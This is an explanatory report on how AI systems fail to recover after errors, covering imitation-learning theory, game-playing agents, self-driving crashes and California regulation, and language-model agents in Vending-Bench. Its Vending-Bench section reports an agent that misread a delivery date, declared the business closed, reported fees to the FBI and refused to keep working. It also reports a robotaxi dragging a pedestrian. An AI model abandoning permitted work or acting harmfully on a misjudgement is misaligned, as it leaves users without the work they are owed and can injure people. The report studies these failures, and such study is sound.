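| 0.0001 | Rest of the run | 48 |
| 0.001 | 50 steps | 47 |
| 0.01 | 5 steps | 48 |
| 0.001 | 5 steps | 5 |

A program that makes an error on one step in 100 and recovers in five steps does as well here as one that errs a hundredth as often but never recovers. So for long tasks, recovering faster can matter more than making fewer errors. The comparison treats all bad steps as equally harmful, which is wrong for a car that can crash in a single bad step.

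Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a more general version of the linear result:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the program's total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. $u$ is the most a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. The error rate $\epsilon$ is now measured on the states the program itself visits.

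The proof replaces the expert with the program one step at a time. For example, the program might act for the first 300 steps and the expert might finish the task. Having the program act for one more step raises the cost only if it chooses a wrong action, and then by at most $u$. All $T$ of these changes add up to at most $uT\epsilon$.

The result depends on $u$ being small. If the expert could get back to normal within a few steps of any mistake, $u$ stays small however long the task is. If even the expert could not recover, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps remaining, and the quadratic growth returns.

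The bound also requires the imitator to have a low error rate in the states that follow its own mistakes. An imitator that errs on one step in 1,000 in the states the expert visits may err far more often after a mistake. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, a training method in which the expert gives the correct action for the states the imitator reaches.

Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use has to rely on its own previous prediction. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, their formula for this example gives about 284 mistakes.

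But this is a worst case, and imitation often works better. DeepMind trained a program purely on human games of StarCraft II, a computer game in which each match involves thousands of decisions. The program won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a Gold-league human. Irpan had not expected imitation to work at all in StarCraft II. He guesses that games by players of widely varying skill already contain many examples of recovery from mistakes. He had noticed something similar in his own work on robots that grasp objects, where adding a little random noise during data collection led to significantly stronger policies.

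### Starting trained agents in unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning should reduce the problem, because the agent learns from the results of its own actions, including its errors. But as it improves, it makes fewer errors and spends less time in the states they lead to. Researchers can test how well it copes with those states by placing it in them directly.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments while avoiding five enemies, and scores by crossing a segment for the first time. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and take the one with the highest estimate, without searching ahead.

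Witty and colleagues built their own version of the game so they could change one thing at a time. They removed up to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or started the player somewhere else. None of these starting states could occur in training, but all made sense under the rules. They also tested states that the agent could have reached but normally did not. They took some of these from games by four human players and some from games by other trained agents, and produced the rest by forcing the agent to make 10 or 20 random moves.

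In one example, marking a single segment as crossed before the game began put the agent slightly closer to completing the level but cut its reward by a factor of about ten. Across the experiments, agents did worst when segments were already crossed or the player started in a new place. They mostly stood still, and often the game ended before they had crossed a single segment.

The agent overestimated the value of every type of unfamiliar state. From the normal start, its estimates were only slightly off, and they were too high about as often as too low. The agent also earned the lowest rewards in the conditions where it overestimated the most. With such estimates, the agent has no internal sign that anything has gone wrong, much like KataGo while the adversary surrounds its ring.

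A harder starting state might explain the low scores, so the researchers trained separate agents from the altered starts. Those agents earned 77% of the normal reward when segments were already crossed and 90% when the player started elsewhere. Good play was still possible in both conditions, so unfamiliarity better explains why some agents stood still. The comparison is less useful for the games with fewer enemies, where the specially trained agent earned only 14% of the normal reward. Removing enemies should make the game easier, so that training run may have gone badly.

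Amidar may exaggerate the effect, because the game is deterministic and always starts the same way. An agent can do well by learning something close to a fixed route, and a small change at the start can make that route useless. Agents trained with 50 random moves at the start of each game scored almost twice as many points from the human players' positions and the altered starts, which supports this explanation.

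*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a similar effect of varied experience in a different task. Agents learned to reach a goal from 40 starting states and were then tested on 40 new ones. Some of the new states differed from the original starts only in the agent's position and direction, so the agent could have reached them during training. It could not have reached the others. Agents that had explored for longer, and so had more varied experience stored for training, did better from both kinds of new state. Their results from the original 40 starts hardly differed, so a test limited to those starts would have missed most of the difference.

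### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

DeepMind's AlphaStar publicly repeated an error in January 2019 while playing StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases in real time. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. AlphaStar learned by imitating human games and then playing against a league of other AlphaStar agents. It used a neural network to choose its actions directly, without searching ahead.

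AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. MaNa played a new version live on 24 January 2019 and won by harassing it with drops, in which a transport lands a few units near the opponent's base and can pick them up again. According to Irpan, AlphaStar could not deal with the drops and wasted time moving its army back and forth across the map. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reported that the harassment also slowed AlphaStar's economy, and that it "made the same mistake over and over again" until MaNa destroyed its base.

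This loop differs from the one in imitation learning, where errors carry the system into stranger and stranger states. AlphaStar's errors returned it to nearly the same state, with MaNa's raiding units intact and AlphaStar's army out of position, so MaNa could repeat the raid. AlphaStar's network kept a memory of earlier events in the game, but its weights did not change during play, so it could respond differently to the fifth raid than to the first only if its training had taught it to.

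DeepMind only partly explained AlphaStar's loss to MaNa. *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the losing version as a prototype that had trained for just seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as human players do. The versions that won in December could see every visible unit on the map at once. David Silver, who worked on AlphaStar, said that MaNa seemed to have found and exploited a weakness, but that it was hard to know whether the camera, the shorter training or something else had caused it. Oriol Vinyals, the project's lead, said that the team had not yet checked what chance of winning AlphaStar predicted during that game. It is therefore unclear whether AlphaStar detected the trouble late or detected it but had no better response.

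Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, suspected that the camera and the short training were mainly responsible. The new version seemed less willing to split its forces, possibly because it could not see distant parts of the map at once. It had also trained only as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa in December.

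But DeepMind's figures weaken the case against the camera. On its internal leaderboard, the version with the camera was almost as strong as the one without. Those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, though, so they might not reflect a weakness that those agents never exploited.

Korzekwa also considered a third possibility, that AlphaStar had such weaknesses all along and MaNa needed several games to find one. This is plausible given how AlphaStar seems to have played later, when it faced the public anonymously from July 2019. In games that players attributed to it, it trapped itself inside its own base with buildings and kept using tactics that were not working. By October, AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, the top league, while using a camera (DeepMind, 2019). This shows that it could play well with a camera, but does not prove that it had learned to handle drops.

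### Distinguishing three causes of continued poor results

A system may do badly for many steps after a surprise because it has reached a state unlike those in its training. It may also be playing well from a worse position, or it may have made a commitment that nobody could reverse. These causes look alike in a record of its scores but need different remedies. More varied training could help with unfamiliar states, but only a different earlier decision could have prevented an irreversible commitment.

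The most useful observation is what a strong player could still achieve from the same state. It divides the loss into two parts:

$$\text{normal} - \text{achieved} = (\text{normal} - \text{attainable}) + (\text{attainable} - \text{achieved})$$

The first part measures how much worse the position is, and the second measures how badly the system plays from there. In Amidar, results from the specially trained agents suggest that about 77% of the normal reward was attainable when segments were already crossed. The original agent achieved about 10% in the example with one crossed segment. If that example is typical, the position explains about 23 percentage points of the loss and the agent's play about 67. This division is rough because the 77% is an average over starts with up to four crossed segments.

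Poor play from a bad position does not prove that the position is unfamiliar. AlphaGo could play badly when it was far behind because its estimates for good and bad moves were nearly equal. A fair test would compare the system's play from the rare position with its play from an equally bad position that was common in training. If it plays badly only from the rare one, unfamiliarity is the likely cause.

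To detect an irreversible commitment, an evaluator can have the strong player take over once just before the suspected action and once just after it. The difference between the two results shows how much the action worsened the outcome, which is the quantity that $u$ limits in the bound of Ross and colleagues. If the second result stays far below the first even when the player has plenty of time, the action was irreversible. KataGo reaches such a point when it misses its last chance to save a ring that it needs to win the game. Other deficits can be gradually reduced by good play. For example, AlphaGo fell behind early in its fifth game against Lee Sedol but was level again by move 90.

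| Cause | Result when a strong player takes over | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar state | Close to normal | The system does better in equally bad states that it knows |
| Worse position | Below normal, but no worse than the system's own result | The system's actions are about as good as the strong player's |
| Irreversible commitment | Much better just before one action than just after it | The difference remains however long the strong player has |

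The strong player can also be a program. For a superhuman Go program, an evaluator could use the same program with much more search, provided the extra search corrects the error. Another option is a second program trained on such states, as in the Amidar experiments.

More than one cause can act in the same run, and an unfamiliar state may itself lead to an irreversible commitment. MaNa thought AlphaStar's main weakness was its reluctance to develop more advanced units, which take time to prepare. By the end of the live game, the army it had chosen to build may have hurt it as much as its response to the raids. If a professional could take over AlphaStar's side after the second raid and win about half the games against MaNa, AlphaStar's position was still sound at that point. Repeating the test after each later raid would show when the position became lost.

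## Self-driving cars after unexpected events

Evidence of how self-driving cars behave after a surprise comes from the records of companies, regulators and crash investigators. Nobody can rewind events on a public road the way an evaluator can return a Go program to the position before its mistake and let a stronger player take over. One of the largest public records is California's count of disengagements, the occasions when a test car's self-driving mode switches off and a person drives.

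### What disengagement reports can show

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to file annual disengagement reports with its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Test cars covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The DMV does not intend the reports to be used to compare companies.

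Such comparisons would be misleading because each company decides when its drivers should take over. A company that tells its drivers to step in at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that lets the car carry on, even if its cars drive better. FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) reported that developers called the data neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of progress. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted in *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, called the reports "effectively meaningless", partly because companies test in very different places.

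The reports also left out commercial passenger service, the driving that matters most to the public, because it operates under deployment permits and the reporting requirement applied only to testing permits.

The main problem with using takeover counts to study collapses is that a takeover ends the episode. The count includes each time a person took control, but it doesn't show whether the car would have corrected itself a second later or crashed. A company can replay the sensor data in a simulator to find out.

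A count of disengagements reveals little about what happened in each one. For example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. About 19 minutes before the crash, the self-driving system alerted its operator and switched itself off. The operator took control three seconds later and turned the system back on ten seconds after that. The operator next took control 0.02 seconds before the impact. Under California's definition, each takeover would have counted as one disengagement.

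### The rules that replaced them

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, hard braking and immobilized vehicles, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old requirement covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV's earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* credits the idea to commenters who wanted to avoid burdensome reports of harmless events.

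A company must now report a system failure when a test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. This rule filters out a lot of noise, but it may also exclude cases like KataGo's, in which every part of the system works as designed. Uber's system, for example, reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the Tempe crash. Whether a misjudgement like the one in that crash counts as "degradation" will depend on how companies and the DMV interpret the word.

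The other two measures, hard braking and immobilized vehicles, are more closely related to what a car does after a surprise. The DMV's proposal of February 2026 defined hard braking as a loss of at least 3 m/s of speed, at a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. The hard-braking measure applied only to testing, while reports of immobilized vehicles also apply to commercial service. A car that stops in the road and cannot continue is a fairly direct case of poor recovery.

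Companies must also submit a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a vehicle is safe. This evidence has to address 14 areas, according to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog. Before a light vehicle can carry passengers commercially, it needs 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 50,000 without one.

Those distances are far too short to expose rare faults. After a serious crash in October 2023 involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault involved could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, 100,000 miles of testing would have at most a 1% chance of including such a collision. Even the 9 million miles that all companies combined drove in a year would include fewer than one on average. Developers therefore also test in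 simulations that concentrate on dangerous situations.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the Tempe crash in detail. A modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 mph at night, with an operator in the driver's seat, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

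Uber's software gave each object a label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other) and predicted its path from two things. One was the goal that usually goes with the label. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, normally continues along that lane. The other was the object's tracking history, the series of places where the sensors had already found it. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what followed:

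| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
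| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

None of these predictions had her crossing the road, though she was crossing it the whole time. The sensors detected her further and further to the right, and a simple extrapolation from those positions would have put her in the car's path. But the system discarded her earlier positions each time it gave her a new label. It never labeled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

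At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then took no action for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to step in, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

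After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. It had slowed mostly for a planned right turn ahead when it hit the woman at 39 mph.

The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, of 5 m/s³. Within them, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at full speed. So a correct prediction within the first 3.5 seconds after the car detected her would have been early enough for it to stop before reaching her.

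Once the emergency had begun, removing only the one-second pause would have helped little. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. Even if it had started braking immediately and its brakes had responded without delay, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph because of the jerk limit. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Slowing the car substantially before impact therefore required changing both the pause and the jerk limit, and Uber changed both.

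The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down towards a mobile phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names this distraction as the probable cause and finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticises Uber's weak safety culture. Uber's system disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever it drove the car, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

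There was little warning in Uber's earlier record. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them, and a test car had struck something in only two.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It replayed the sensor data from Tempe through the new version, which identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that Uber repaired this fault, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual road users, since the engineers knew which case the new version would face.

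### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed a junction against the signal and stopped in the far lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both parts. Koopman advises treating the investigation with some caution because Cruise commissioned it and parts of the technical analysis are heavily redacted.

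The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian continuously for more than half a minute. While she crossed its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's route, not with each other.

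A Nissan hit a pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. A camera on the robotaxi recorded the first impact, but about a second later the software lost track of her, and after that it recognised her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that instant would have avoided contact. The command came half a second later, so the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

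Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. That is plausible for a driver who reacts only when she lands in the lane. Exponent also thought the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, by which 2.1 seconds passed between that impact and the last moment to brake in time.

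After the second impact, the car responded much worse than a careful driver would have. Its collision detector registered the impact at once, then used tracking data from just before contact to work out where on the car it had occurred. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, detected only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact.

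A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was. A side collision triggered a milder response, pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after coming to rest, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

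The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the monitoring software treated as a vehicle fault. Without that fault, the car might have continued the manoeuvre for up to 100 feet. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

AlphaGo and KataGo were slow to detect that anything had gone wrong. Cruise's car detected the collision immediately but misclassified it, and so quickly responded in the wrong way.

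### The minimal risk condition

Cruise's car was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that a self-driving vehicle enters when it cannot or should not finish its trip. It is the industry's main form of graceful degradation, since a car without a driver has nobody to hand control to. Cruise ranked the possible faults and gave each level its own response:

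| Level | State of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Finish the day's work |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over to a safe place and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
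| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

This design is sensible for faults in the car's own equipment, because the car loses its abilities step by step, with stopping, the most important, last. It works less well when the equipment is fine but the car is wrong about what is happening on the street. After the collision, Cruise's car was still able to pull over, so the levels did not prevent it from doing so.

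The word "minimal" is also too strong. Koopman points out that the engineering standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available. A car that stops in its lane can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision, but pulling over requires moving, which is dangerous when someone may be under the car.

A rough calculation shows how certain a car should be before it moves after a collision. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is trapped, $H$ the harm that moving would do in that case, and $h$ the expected harm from staying in the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

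$$pH < h$$

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as the expected harm from blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only when $p$ is below 0.1%. Cruise's software probably had no good basis for such confidence, because the car had just hit an object that the software could not classify, and its rules treated any such object as a possible pedestrian.

The car would have had to wait only a few seconds for remote help. Cruise's remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision. He suspects that Cruise's designers had the car pull over because of public anger about robotaxis that had stalled and blocked traffic. After the crash, Cruise updated the software so that a car would stay still in the same situation.

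### Waymo's power cut and freeway closures

Having cars wait for a person can also fail. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark, and many cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent confirmation requests to remote staff at the same time.

Suppose 20 people answer such requests, spending 30 seconds on each. Together they can handle 40 a minute. If ten requests a minute come in on an ordinary day, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises that to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits 15 minutes.

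In this example, a single car waiting cautiously at a dark junction would do little harm, but the same event affects every car at once. A fallback that degrades gracefully for one car can therefore fail abruptly for a fleet, and tests on one car at a time cannot reveal this. Letting cars act more often without human help shortens the queue, but it may conflict with the lesson of the Cruise crash, in which the car did its worst damage by acting on its own. A developer could resolve some of this conflict by having cars request help only when a mistake would be hard to undo, as after a collision.

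In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a separate incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety.

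The restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo's cars may still use city streets. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely. Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides everywhere. Five of its 13 operating areas had freeway service, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

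These entries look more like a recurring weakness than chance, because similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. Cars in one fleet generally run the same software, so a closure that misleads one will tend to mislead others. Similarly, KataGo still lost to new kinds of ring after training on rings. But it is unclear from the public accounts what Waymo's cars detected. They may have missed the cones and signs, recognised them but misjudged which lanes were open, or understood the closure too late to leave safely, and each of these problems would need a different repair.

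### A good average and a rare collapse

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. Waymo also says that nobody was injured in the freeway incidents.

An average like this can hide a rare fault. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. A fault like Cruise's could cause a collision that risks injury once every 10 million miles, the high end of the company's estimate. If every such collision injured someone, the fault would add 27 injury crashes, and the reduction would shrink only from 82% to about 79.5%.

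Waymo's record of 270 million miles rules out collapses frequent and severe enough to cancel the benefit of the cars' ordinary driving. It is much stronger evidence about whether robotaxis reduce injuries than a handful of famous crashes. But it provides almost no information about how a car behaves after misreading a situation, because it counts outcomes and not what the car did before them. It also probably contains far more city driving than freeway driving, so it is weaker evidence about freeway closures.

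The crash investigations have the opposite bias, because investigators reconstruct an event in this detail only when someone is badly hurt. The cases therefore leave out misjudgements from which a car recovered smoothly, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a surprise leads to a collapse.

### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

KataGo chooses its moves with one network and a search. A self-driving car like Uber's or Cruise's passes information through a chain of modules that detect objects, track them, predict their paths and plan a route, so an error in one module can cause a different kind of error in a later one. In Tempe, uncertainty about how to label the woman led to a confident prediction that she was standing still. In San Francisco, poor tracking led to a wrong estimate of the point of impact, which made the car choose the wrong manoeuvre.

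Several of the decisive faults were not learned. Uber's engineers programmed the one-second pause and the rule that discarded tracking history. Cruise's car followed a protocol that assigned a response to each type of collision, and its map contained an error. More training data would not have removed any of these faults. They resemble the interaction between scoring rules and stopping rules that Berliner found in chess programs more than they resemble KataGo's misjudged rings.

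Faults in hand-written code are also easier to repair than learned ones once someone has found them. Cruise had an update ready within a month of its crash, whereas KataGo's developers have trained it on rings for years without removing the weakness. But not every fault in a self-driving car is easy to repair, as Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones shows.

Both players in Go also see the whole board, so KataGo had all the information it needed to save its ring but evaluated the position wrongly. A car has to act on a partial view, and its own movement can make that view worse. When Cruise's car reached the pedestrian, its body hid most of her from the lidar. Better judgement would have helped only if the software had also remembered that a person had been there a moment before.

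A self-driving car also has much less time to correct a mistake than a Go program or a system working on a long task. AlphaGo played poorly for more than a dozen moves after its estimate fell, and errors in a long task can compound over hundreds of steps. A Go program may still win if it detects its mistake ten moves late, but even a one-second delay can be too long for a car. Cruise's car went from impact to final stop in 8.8 seconds, and a single wrong decision in that time did irreversible harm.

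## Language-model agents after unexpected results

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools and reading the results. To answer a question about a company's sales, for example, it might find a file, query a database and add up the figures. It usually has more time than a car to correct a mistake, because many of its errors do no damage until it delivers an answer or takes an irreversible action, such as sending a payment.

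Much of the explanation for Go does not apply directly to language-model agents. They usually have no explicit value estimate, such as KataGo's 99%, to compare with the outcome, and they do not search a tree of possible futures before each step. But they act on an implicit judgement that their plan is working, since they continue with it until something in their input prompts a change. That judgement can be wrong, as a value estimate can, and researchers have to infer it from what an agent writes and does next.

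A language-model agent's mistake can affect later steps both through its consequences and as an example in the model's input. Much of that input, called the context, is the agent's own earlier output. Go programs mostly avoid the second effect because they start each search from the board position, which holds no record of how they misjudged it.

### Errors that return as input

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a very simple task to isolate the effect of a model's own errors. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. The next addition is about as easy after a mistake as before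 one, so increased difficulty cannot explain later errors.

The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If a model is right on each turn with a constant probability $p$, half of its runs are still free of mistakes after

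$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

turns, which is about 69 turns when $p$ is 0.99. The models failed sooner because their accuracy fell as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with an artificial history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, so the longer context explained part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

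Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they too became less accurate as the history contained more errors. A plausible reason is that language models learn largely by predicting how a text is most likely to continue, and a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

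Feedback of this kind need not run out of control. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of turns when its history is correct, and that its error rate rises by $b$ percentage points for each percentage point of wrong answers in the history. Its error rate then tends towards

$$\frac{1\%}{1-b}$$

That is 2% if $b$ is 0.5 and 10% if $b$ is 0.9. Errors take over only if $b$ is close to 1. In this simple model, the effect usually causes a gradual decline. A sudden collapse requires either very strong feedback or a mistake that also has serious consequences.

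The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, and their earlier reasoning no longer appears in their context.

Asking a model to check its previous total was less successful. Checking helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled up its context and the model did worse later. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably, but this would not suit a task whose early details matter later.

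The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic tests. They judged that this effect resembled about 20% of failures in GAIA, a set of general research questions, 33% in a shopping task, and 48% in a text-based household task. These figures are rough because an early mistake may also make the next step harder.

### A misread delivery date

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and instructs a second agent to do physical work such as stocking the machine. Each step is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages. In most runs, the agent's context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, or word fragments, though it could save notes.

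Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218. The one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model failed badly in some runs.

The failures usually began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent treated the goods as delivered on the morning of that date. It told the second agent to stock the machine, and the second agent reported an error because the goods had not arrived yet. Waiting for the delivery notice or checking again later would have solved the problem.

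In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead concluded that the system had failed and announced that the business was closing. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. At message 391 it refused to continue, and it never resumed work before the run ended at message 1,076. By the agent's own count, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. A competent shopkeeper taking over at that point could have continued almost normally, so nearly all of the loss came from the agent's later actions.

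The worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same misreading. Later, the agent described its tool calls in ordinary sentences, which had no effect, for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Each failed attempt added another example of the wrong format to its context, so this may be an extreme case of the effect Sinha and colleagues found.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from an email's date that it had tried to stock the goods before they arrived, and it went on to make some sales. This run went through all three stages of a collapse, and late detection caused most of the harm.

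A full context does not explain these failures well. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, though this is weak evidence because it rests on only nine averages. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context than with a smaller one, which fits the idea that old material in the context does harm.

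### Newer models in the same business

The 2025 scores are out of date. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, now uses a version that lasts a full simulated year and counts only the final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The table shows average results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) alongside the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn.

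| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

These agents still run the business far from perfectly, but lower earnings do not necessarily mean that the business collapsed. The leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists a spread of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra. The spread would have been more than $3,000 if even one of its five or six runs had ended with nothing, so Astra had no total failure like Sonnet's in 2025, although a shorter interruption could be hidden in the average.

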